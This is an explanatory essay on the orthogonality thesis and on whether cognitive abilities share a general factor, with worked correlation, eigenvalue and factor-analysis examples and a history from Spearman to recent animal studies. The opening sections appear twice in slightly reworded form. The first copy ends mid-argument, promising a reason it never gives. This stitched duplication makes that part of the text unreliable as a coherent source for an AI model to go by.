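# Intelligence, goals and cognitive abilities: which vary independently and which go together

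## Three senses in which two traits can be independent

Two questions about minds, human or artificial, are easy to confuse. The first is whether a mind of any level of intelligence could have any goal. A skilled locksmith, for example, could use the same skill to help tenants or burglars. The second is whether being good at one mental task goes with being good at others, as when the pupils near the top in mathematics are mostly near the top in French too. Philosophers and AI researchers argue about the first question, usually under the name of the orthogonality thesis. Psychologists have worked on the second since 1904, and AI researchers now ask it about language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. People discussing either question call traits "independent", and they mean at least three different things by it.

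### Intelligence, goals and abilities

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality: skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. A foolish goal does not make an agent less intelligent in this sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but notes that the man might plan superbly around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so be highly intelligent.

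A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, as saving money usually is. Instrumental goals depend on intelligence, because a capable planner revises them as new information comes in. The dispute about independence is therefore only about terminal goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same distinction: intelligence determines how effectively an agent reaches its goals, and values determine which goals it pursues. Classical decision theory assumes this separation, using one set of variables for what the agent knows about the world and another for what it prefers. The paper rejects the separation for realistic minds. Whether or not the paper is right, the mathematics cannot be evidence for the separation, because decision theorists assumed it from the start.

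A cognitive ability is how well a person or machine does at some class of mental tasks, and researchers infer it from test scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026), describes the hierarchy that many psychologists use. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities like reasoning, which are weighted combinations of tasks, are above them, and one general factor is at the top. Instrumental rationality is not part of this hierarchy. A test battery measures some of it, for example through planning problems, but also measures things like vocabulary that have little to do with planning. Findings about abilities therefore apply only roughly to intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

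Researchers usually measure whether two abilities go together with the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it, they convert each score to the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above or below the average, multiply each person's two converted scores, and average the products. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on one typically score about half a standard deviation above average on the other.

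### In principle, in construction, in a population

Two traits are independent in principle if every combination of them is possible, however rare or hard to build. They are independent in construction if someone can build or change one without extra effort and without affecting the other. They are independent in a population if they are uncorrelated among the minds that exist.

Imagine a factory that makes 200 robots. Half have an advanced planner and half a basic one. A switch on the back sets each robot's terminal goal, which is to sort red blocks or to sort blue blocks. The customers who pay for the advanced planner happen to want red blocks sorted, so 95 of the 100 advanced robots leave the factory set to red, against 5 of the 100 basic ones. Counting "advanced" and "red" as 1 and "basic" and "blue" as 0, the correlation between planner and goal is

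(95 × 95 − 5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.9.

Anyone who guesses that an advanced robot has the red goal will be right 19 times out of 20. Yet all four combinations of ability and goal are possible, as the ten exceptions show, and flicking the switch changes any robot's goal. The correlation may vanish if customers' tastes change next year, even if the engineering stays the same.

Suppose instead that the goal and the planner share a circuit, so that changing the goal damages the robot's planning and the repair takes a month. The factory pays for the repairs and ships 50 red and 50 blue robots of each type. The correlation is zero and every combination is still possible, but the two traits are no longer independent in construction. A combination can also be impossible without this showing up as a correlation in the population. Bostrom grants that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory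 to hold very complex motivations, but if nobody builds a system that simple, the limit won't affect the correlation.

If engineers can freely set one trait at every level of the other, then every combination of the two must be possible. But every combination could be possible even if engineers couldn't freely choose among them. Neither fact is enough to infer how the traits are distributed in the existing population, because that depends on what people chose to build or what evolution favoured.

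The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system some chosen goal need not be easy in practice. The general factor is a finding about a population, a single dimension that summarises what people's scores on many tests share. It relates abilities to one another, while the thesis relates ability to goals, so both can be true. The factory's advanced robots might beat the basic ones on every test anybody devised, which would give the tests a strong general factor, and the switch on the back would still work just as well.

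The debate includes a version of independence in construction. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake is possible. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and its goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have none either.

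This is close to independence in construction but I would not equate them, and the entry gives the reason.

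## Three senses in which two traits can be independent

Two questions about minds, human or artificial, are easy to confuse. The first is whether a mind of any level of intelligence could have any goal. A skilled locksmith, for instance, may use the same skill to let tenants back into their flats or to let burglars in. Philosophers and AI researchers debate this question, usually under the name of the orthogonality thesis. The second is whether being good at one mental task goes with being good at others. A school may find, for example, that most of the pupils near the top in mathematics are also near the top in French. Psychologists have studied this question since 1904, and AI researchers now ask it about language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In discussing both questions, people describe traits as "independent", and they mean at least three different things by it.

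### Intelligence, goals and abilities

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might plan superbly around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so be highly intelligent.

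A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, as saving money is for most people. Instrumental goals depend on intelligence, because a capable planner revises them as new information comes in, so the dispute about independence is only about terminal goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same distinction between intelligence, which determines how effectively an agent reaches its goals, and values, which determine what those goals are. Classical decision theory builds in this separation by using one set of variables for what the agent knows about the world and another for what it prefers. The paper rejects the separation as a picture of realistic minds. Even if the paper is wrong, the mathematics cannot be evidence for the separation, because decision theorists assumed it from the start.

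A cognitive ability is how well a person or machine does at some class of mental tasks, and researchers infer it from test scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) sets out a hierarchy that many psychologists use. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities like reasoning, which are weighted combinations of tasks, are above them, and one general factor is at the top. The hierarchy has no entry for instrumental rationality, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. A test battery samples some of it, for example through planning problems, but also samples things like vocabulary that have little to do with planning. Findings about abilities therefore apply only roughly to intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

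Researchers usually measure whether two abilities go together by their correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it, they convert each score to the number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) it lies above or below the average, multiply each person's two converted scores together, and average the products. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on one typically score about half a standard deviation above average on the other.

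### In principle, in construction, in a population

Two traits are independent in principle if every combination of them is possible, however rare or hard to build. They are independent in construction if someone can build or change one without extra effort or side effects on the other. They are independent in a population if they are uncorrelated among existing minds.

Imagine a factory that makes 200 robots. Half have an advanced planner and half a basic one. A switch on the back sets each robot's terminal goal, which is to sort red blocks or to sort blue blocks. The customers who pay for the advanced planner happen to want red blocks sorted, so 95 of the 100 advanced robots leave the factory set to red, against 5 of the 100 basic ones. Counting "advanced" and "red" as 1 and "basic" and "blue" as 0, the correlation between planner and goal is

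(95 × 95 − 5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.9.

Anyone who guesses "red" for an advanced robot will be right 19 times out of 20. Yet all four combinations of the two traits are possible, as the ten exceptions show, and flicking the switch changes any robot's goal. If customers' tastes change next year, the correlation may disappear even though the engineering stays the same.

Now suppose that the goal sits in the same circuit as the planner, so that altering it damages the robot's planning and the repair takes a month. The factory pays for the repairs and ships 50 red and 50 blue robots of each type. The correlation is zero and every combination is still possible, but the goal and the planning are no longer independent in construction. Some combinations can also be impossible without this showing up in a population's correlations. Bostrom grants that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory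 to hold very complex motivations, but if nobody builds anything that simple, the limit won't affect any measured correlation.

If engineers can freely set one trait at every level of the other, then every combination of the two must be possible. The converse doesn't hold, because a combination can be possible even if engineers have no way to produce it. Neither kind of independence is enough to infer how the traits are distributed in the existing population, which depends on what people chose to build or what evolution favoured.

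The orthogonality thesis says that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal need not be easy in practice. The general factor is a finding about a population, a single dimension that summarises what people's scores on many tests share. It relates abilities to one another, while the thesis relates ability to goals, so both can be true. If the factory's advanced robots beat the basic ones on every test, the tests would have a strong general factor, and the switch on the back would still work just as well.

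An idea similar to independence in construction appears in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and the only difficulty is that of making paperclips. To support the strong form, the entry imagines aliens offering humanity a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have none either. This argument concerns how complicated the finished agent must be, but an engineer also has to get the goal into the machine. The entry allows that some goals may be much harder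 to build and test than others, and that some designs accept only certain kinds of goal.

Readers do confuse these senses. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two small polls of readers. In the first, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that the first wording was ambiguous. Still, its objection to the name seems fair, since many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". Bostrom did describe intelligence and motivation as orthogonal axes on a graph, but the points on that graph are possible agents, not a sample of actual ones.

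### Putting goals on a scale

The same post raises a problem with the graph: "What would the y-axis represent?" Goals cannot be ranked from low to high the way test scores can. Counting grains of sand is neither more nor less of a goal than computing digits of pi, so intelligence cannot be correlated with "goals" as such. A researcher who wants a correlation has to pick a quantity that can be ordered, such as the share of questions a model answers honestly, and correlate ability with that.

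A different stand-in for goals, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, may give a different correlation, and neither correlation is the true one. Any such stand-in also measures conduct, and the same conduct can come from different terminal goals. A shopkeeper may give correct change out of honesty or to keep customers coming back, and we can't tell which by counting how often the change is correct.

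Two traits can also be related even when their correlation is zero. Suppose weak models answer honestly anywhere between 10% and 90% of the time, spread evenly, while every strong model does so exactly half the time. The correlation between strength and honesty is zero, but if you know a model is strong, you know exactly how often it answers honestly. The forum post calls this pattern convergence, meaning that the more intelligent an agent is, the more predictable its motivations are.

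### How a principal component summarises many tests

With more than two tests, researchers arrange the correlations in a table called a correlation matrix. Here is one for three imaginary tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Map reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All the correlations between different tests are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. *PCA, eigen decomposition and SVD*, a set of university course notes, explains it as drawing new axes through the data. The first axis runs in the direction in which the scores spread out most, and each later axis is at right angles to the earlier ones. The variance (the square of the standard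 deviation) along an axis is its eigenvalue.

Multiplying a matrix by one of its eigenvectors gives the same set of weights multiplied by a single number, the eigenvalue. For the three tests, the weights (1, 1, 1) add up the scores. Each row of the matrix gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the result is (2, 2, 2) and the eigenvalue is 2. The weights (1, −1, 0), which compare vocabulary with arithmetic, give (0.5, −0.5, 0), so their eigenvalue is 0.5. The weights (1, 1, −2), which compare map reading with the other two tests, also have an eigenvalue of 0.5. Each test has a variance of 1 after rescaling, so the total variance is 3. The first component, with an eigenvalue of 2, accounts for 2 of the 3, or 67%.

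The baseline for that figure is 33%, because three unrelated tests would have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, and each component would hold a third of the variance. The share also depends on the number of tests. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, so the first component of ten tests correlating at 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 5.5 and holds 55% of the variance, although each pair of tests is as closely related as before.

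Factor analysis, a related method, first splits the variance in each test's scores into a part shared with the other tests and a part specific to that test. Applied to the table above, it gives one factor that correlates at about 0.71 with every test and so accounts for half of the variance (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5). Percentages from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

### A summary of a population is not a cause in one mind

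Different causes can produce the same table, so the 67% need not be the size of something inside each test-taker. One possible cause is a single resource that everybody has some amount of and that all three tests draw on. But suppose instead that there are three unrelated mental processes, X, Y and Z, which vary equally from person to person. Each test uses two of them in equal measure: vocabulary uses X and Y, arithmetic uses Y and Z, and map reading uses X and Z. Any two tests then share one of their two processes and correlate at exactly 0.5. This produces the same table and the same eigenvalues, although no process is used in all three tests.

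Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) argue in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* that a general factor follows mathematically from the positive correlations among tests (the positive manifold), but need not explain them. They favour a theory in which overlapping processes produce the correlations and the general factor is the result. Deciding between that theory and a common cause would require a different kind of evidence from the three-test table.

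In language models, a further candidate is model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed benchmark results (scores on standard sets of tasks) and found that the dominant dimension is largely a proxy for size. Size may well help to cause high scores, but it is a fact about how developers built the model, and calling it "reasoning ability" would explain nothing.

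Under a strict standard set by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, an ability causes test scores only if the ability exists and differences in it produce the differences in scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet meet this standard for language models, because researchers who trace their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks like addition, not for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben prefers an older account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to test results. This account lets researchers talk about reasoning in a model without claiming to have found a mechanism for it.

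A stable pattern across people may be absent within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a comparison in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people. When individuals were followed over time, some showed no correlation, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) ran the equivalent test for mental abilities. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days each, then compared the correlations across people with those across each person's days. They used an index that reaches 3 when the first component weights all nine tasks equally. Differences between people scored 2.93. Day-to-day variation within a person averaged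 2.08, and 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. For almost all the tasks, equations based on differences between people predicted these detrended ups and downs no better than assuming that each person would perform at their own average.

This does not rule out a common cause of the differences between people. As Schmiedek and colleagues note, genes differ from one person to the next but do not change from day to day, so they could raise or lower all of someone's scores together without affecting how those scores vary daily.

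## Whether human mental abilities go together, 1904 to the present

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found this so often since 1904 that few still dispute it, but they disagree about the cause and about how much one person's abilities can differ despite the pattern.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

The field began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell which of two nearly identical notes was higher. The clearest results came from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. Spearman had the boys' examination results in four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent and their pitch test scores. The main correlations were based on only 22 boys.

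| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

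The correlations are all positive, and they fall fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and explained it by a single general factor, which psychologists now call *g*. If two subjects are related only because both depend on *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with *g*. A subject that depends more on *g* than another should then correlate more strongly with every other subject, and by the same ratio each time. Classics correlates with French, English and music 1.24, 1.22 and 1.24 times as strongly as mathematics does. For pitch the ratio is 1.47, but a sample of 22 is too small to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

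Spearman also realised that unreliable measurement lowers correlations, and he worked out a correction that psychologists still use. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, and the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Pitch discrimination correlated with overall school rank at 0.68. With reliabilities of 0.64 for pitch discrimination and 0.95 for school rank, the corrected correlation was 0.68 / √(0.64 × 0.95) = 0.87. Spearman partly guessed the 0.64 because he lacked independent repeats of the pitch test.

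Spearman concluded that different branches of intellectual activity correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets left open whether there was one function or several, which his successors disputed for decades. He also found an exception among closely related subjects. Two Latin exam papers had something in common that two French papers did not share, and he estimated this separate part at about a quarter of what the papers in each pair had in common.

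In the full theory, each test score was *g* plus a factor specific to that test plus some noise. No two tests should then correlate once a researcher subtracts the contribution of *g*. This prediction failed for larger and more varied sets of tests, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), because tests of similar things, such as two vocabulary tests, usually share something beyond what all tests share.

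The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone therefore looked for several factors at once. For his best-known battery, published in 1938, 240 students took 57 tests. Factor analysis can show how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores, but it does not determine where the axes go, just as a map can be drawn with any direction at the top. Thurstone placed the axes so that each test depended on as few factors as possible. He called the resulting factors primary mental abilities. They included verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and spatial visualisation, and at first his model had no general factor above them.

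In 1938 Thurstone kept the axes at right angles, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. When he later let the angles vary, the axes that best fitted the groups of tests were less than 90 degrees apart. The correlation between two factors is the cosine of the angle between their axes, so factors 60 degrees apart correlate at 0.5. Thurstone (1944), in *Second-Order Factors*, illustrated correlated factors with a collection of boxes. He measured each box in many ways, such as the area of the top or the diagonal of the front, and analysed the measurements as if they were test scores. The analysis recovered three factors: length, width and height. These were correlated because longer boxes tend to be wider and taller. A second analysis, of the correlations among the three factors, gave a single "size" factor.

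A general factor may only summarize separate abilities, as the size of a box summarizes its length, width and height. Thurstone warned that it might also reflect only how the researcher had chosen the people to test. If it kept appearing in groups chosen in different ways, he thought researchers should look for its cause.

The choice of method mattered too. Holzinger and Harman's *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses* (1938) re-analysed Thurstone's 57 tests with a technique that allows for a general factor alongside narrower group factors. Its group factors agreed closely with Thurstone's, so psychologists could accept the abilities Thurstone identified without giving up Spearman's *g*.

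John Carroll combined the two in 1993. After re-analysing more than 460 sets of test results, he proposed a three-level hierarchy like the one Freiesleben describes, with *g* at the top. His middle level has about eight broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (acquired through learning).

### How much *g* accounts for

Reviews such as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* usually estimate that *g* accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the same range for the first principal component. Shalizi's estimate is lower, at around a third. The estimates differ partly because of the choice between principal components and factor analysis, and partly because of the number and mix of tests. About half is a fair figure for a typical battery, though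 it is not a fixed property of human intelligence.

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested whether different batteries measure the same *g*. If a battery of word puzzles gave one general factor and a battery of shape puzzles gave another, *g* would depend on who chose the tests. The participants were 436 adults from a study of twins raised apart, including some of the twins' relatives and spouses. Most of them took three batteries, with 42 tests in all. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a well-known IQ test. The general factors extracted separately from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

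These correlations are between estimated factors, which exclude whatever is peculiar to single tests or narrow groups of tests. People's total scores on the three batteries would correlate less strongly. Some tests also correlated with *g* much more strongly than others. The correlation was 0.85 for a test about family trees and around 0.81 for each of three vocabulary tests, but only 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots. In this sample, *g* accounts for 38% of the variance in test scores, which is the average of all 42 squared correlations. Johnson and colleagues stress that the rest is not all noise, since many of the narrower abilities also correlated across batteries. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the main result with five batteries.

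### Why the correlations are positive

The simplest explanation is that one property of the mind or brain affects performance on every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen favoured the speed or efficiency of neural processing. However, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that a century of research has produced no consensus on what the property is. Spearman's version also implies that if a person's mental energy varied from day to day, their scores on all the tests would rise and fall together. Schmiedek and colleagues found little sign of this after removing slow trends.

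In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can appear to share a general factor when none exists. He made up ten "tests" out of dice. The score on each test was the total of a certain set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36 boys, and the marks met Spearman's own criterion for a general factor.

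The calculation is easy to follow with a larger pool. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, each of them strong in some people and weak in others. Each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of the 500 elements used. Any two tests will have about 250 elements in common. The correlation between them is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

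250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5.

When ten tests correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance, which is about what psychologists find in people. Yet each element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten tests, so only about one of the 1,000 elements is general in that sense, and it makes up a five-hundredth of each score.

The same model reproduces the finding of Johnson and colleagues. If a second battery also has ten tests, each using its own random half of the elements, the total scores on the two batteries will correlate at 50 / 55, or about 0.91. Their general factors will correlate at almost exactly 1, because both estimate the sum of the whole pool. Agreement between batteries is therefore good evidence that *g* does not depend on a particular choice of tests, but it can't distinguish a single cause from a large pool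 of small ones.

Thomson cautioned against concluding that general ability is a fiction. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not establish it. Later statisticians have agreed that the two theories fit the data equally well. *Measuring mental capacity* describes them as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about the brain.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson implicitly assumed general ability. Any element in Thomson's pool can contribute to any test, so each element is already a small piece of general ability. Thomson also had to assume that each test uses a fixed fraction of the pool. If two tests use fractions *p* and *q*, they correlate at √(*pq*), the same correlation that Spearman's theory gives if the tests correlate with *g* at √*p* and √*q*.

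Tredoux has a point. In the example above, the sum of a person's 1,000 elements correlates with each test at 0.71, and it can reasonably be called general ability. But because it is a sum of independent parts and not a single cause, no one drug or gene could raise it very far, and two people could have the same total without sharing any particular strength. The harder problem for Thomson's theory is that real abilities do not look like random draws. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports two of Jensen and Hans Eysenck's objections. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. And repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks seem to have much in common.

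In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to read, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own potential plus a fraction *m* of the other's final level. If the two potentials are independent and vary equally from child to child, the final abilities correlate at 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). An *m* of only 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47, so fairly weak mutual help is enough to produce a sizeable correlation between abilities with no common cause.

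If mutualism is right, training one ability should improve others at least a little. Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed trials of brain-training programmes in 2016 and found little evidence that practice on one task improves performance on distantly related ones. This is evidence against strong mutual effects between distantly related abilities. It is weaker evidence against small effects that build up over childhood, because a few weeks of training would not reveal them.

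Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward the fourth explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that each test uses many processes and that different tests share some of them. But they single out the processes that control attention and hold information in mind, because a wide range of tasks needs them. They also drop Thomson's assumption that scores are simple sums, in which strong elements make up for weak ones, and argue that one weak process can limit performance even when the others are strong. Suppose a puzzle requires a person to keep the instructions in mind, which they manage 60% of the time, and to rotate a shape, which they manage 90% of the time. They will solve 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of such puzzles. Perfect rotation would raise this to only 60%.

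These explanations can be combined, and more than one is probably at work. Process overlap seems the most promising of the four, because it specifies processes that researchers can measure separately and does not require every process to take part in every test. But correlations among adults' test scores will not show which explanations are correct. Researchers would need to follow children as their abilities develop, or change one process and see which others change.

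### The charge that *g* is a statistical myth

Shalizi goes further than Thomson. His main objection, shared by Schmank and colleagues, is that a general factor follows automatically from positive correlations, so finding one adds nothing to the observation that the correlations are positive. Even a factor that accounts for a large share of the variance adds little. When Shalizi assigned random positive correlations to five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

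Shalizi then updated Thomson's dice experiment. In his simulation, 1,000 imaginary people took 11 tests that depended on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which played a part in every test. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check showed no need for a second. That percentage was higher than usual, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. Shalizi also objects that psychologists judge a new intelligence test partly by whether it correlates with existing ones, so tests that don't may never be included in a battery.

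Much of this is correct, and it refutes the argument that *g* must be a real cause because the first factor is large. The best reply is that the positive correlations still need explaining. Mathematically, people who are good with words could be worse than average with shapes, as they might be if the two abilities competed for the same brain tissue. Psychologists looked for such trade-offs and rarely found them. Selective test-building can't fully explain the correlations, because Spearman's schoolmasters did not design their Latin and mathematics exams to correlate with each other or with a test of musical pitch.

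Shalizi acknowledges that the biggest problem with Thomson's alternative model is that it produces data that fit a single factor too well. His simulated data passed a check that real test batteries, such as the Wechsler, fail. Real abilities come in clusters, which a model of randomly shared elements doesn't produce.

*g* predicts success at school and work, as its defenders often point out, but a useful predictor need not be a single cause. Shalizi gives the example of a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, though nobody would take it for one underlying trait.

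### Abilities that separate

Even if *g* accounts for only about half of the variance in test scores, the evidence suggested for a long time that the other half mattered little. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) cites an estimate by Robert Thorndike that *g* accounts for 80 to 90% of the power of tests to predict academic achievement. In studies of job training and productivity, test scores correlated with performance at less than 0.10 after *g* was removed.

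Coyle's own research suggests otherwise. He and David Pillow took scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, and removed the part that a separate measure of *g* could account for. The remainder predicted first-year college grades almost as well as *g* did, with standardised effects of about 0.30 for both. In a later study of 160,670 students, those whose mathematics scores were high relative to their general level got better grades in science and engineering and worse grades in the humanities. Students who were relatively strong in reading and writing showed the opposite pattern. These effects were smaller, at about 0.17.

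Some of the opposite signs are arithmetical, because once *g* is removed, anyone who is relatively good at one thing must be relatively bad at another. But this can't explain the choices people make years later. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed children who had scored in the top 1% at about age 12. Their combined mathematics and verbal scores predicted how much they achieved as adults, while the difference between the two scores predicted their field. Those who were relatively better at mathematics tended to earn patents and work in engineering, and those who were relatively better on the verbal tests tended to write books and work in journalism.

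The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different decisions. An employer who wants to predict how well applicants will do in a job they have already chosen learns most from their general level. The differences between a student's abilities are more useful to a careers adviser who wants to know which job would suit that student.

Brain damage separates abilities much more sharply than test scores do. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Such selective damage is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every test uses a random half of one pool, because losing a small part of the pool should lower every score slightly. Spearman's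 theory of *g* accommodates it more easily, because it gives each test a specific factor that an injury could destroy.

A case like Molaison's doesn't conflict with the correlations either. Almost everyone who takes an IQ test has intact temporal lobes, so we can learn little from differences between healthy people about what happens when one of these regions is missing. In the terms used earlier, memory and reasoning can be correlated in a population while being at least partly independent in construction.

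Savants, people with one outstanding skill and low ability in most other areas, are evidence on whether mental abilities can in principle vary independently. Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a British man called Christopher who could not live independently and scored far below average on non-verbal tests, but could communicate in more than 15 languages. Spearman had noticed a milder case in 1904, when the best musician in the preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually". He replied, rightly for the schoolboy, that a correlation describes a tendency and even predicts how many exceptions there should be. Cases as extreme as Christopher's are too rare to affect a correlation, but they show that a great talent for languages does not require high ability all round.

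Mental abilities may also correlate less strongly among high scorers than among low scorers. Spearman suspected this in the 1920s and compared it to diminishing returns in economics. In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found correlations up to twice as high in groups with low IQs as in groups with high IQs. But in 1996, Ian Deary and colleagues found only a small difference among more than 10,000 Irish schoolchildren.

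Researchers still dispute the size of the effect because the tests themselves can produce it. If a vocabulary test is too easy, the best candidates all score close to full marks, so their scores barely differ and hardly correlate with anything. Aja Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that such lopsided score distributions could explain many of the earlier findings. If the effect is real, process overlap theory can explain it. People with excellent control of attention are seldom held back by their attention, so their scores depend more on the particular skills each test requires.

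### General factors in mice and other animals

Animals provide a useful comparison because they have had no schooling or training in taking tests. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including navigating mazes, telling odours apart and learning to fear a signal. Mice that learned quickly in one task tended to learn quickly in the others, and the first component accounted for 38% of the variance.

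Five unrelated tasks would already give a share of 20%, so 38% is less similar to the human figure than it sounds. If all the correlations were equal, a share of 38% would mean they were only about 0.22, less than half the 0.5 in the worked example of ten human tests.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the wider evidence in 2017 and concluded that general intelligence is probably present in rodents and primates. They distinguished between whether individuals of the same species differ in general ability, as Matzel's mice seemed to, and whether species do, so that monkey species that are good at using tools also tend to be good at social learning. A positive answer to one question would not settle the other. Their article drew 28 published commentaries, and several commentators doubted that positive correlations were evidence of general intelligence.

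A later meta-analysis partly supports that doubt. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in non-human animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If ten tasks all correlated with each other at 0.185, their first principal component would explain 27% of the variance, compared with 55% if they correlated at 0.5.

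Some of the gap between animals and people may come from measurement error. An animal's score often depends on a few trials and on whether the animal was hungry or frightened that day. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average correlation to 0.37.

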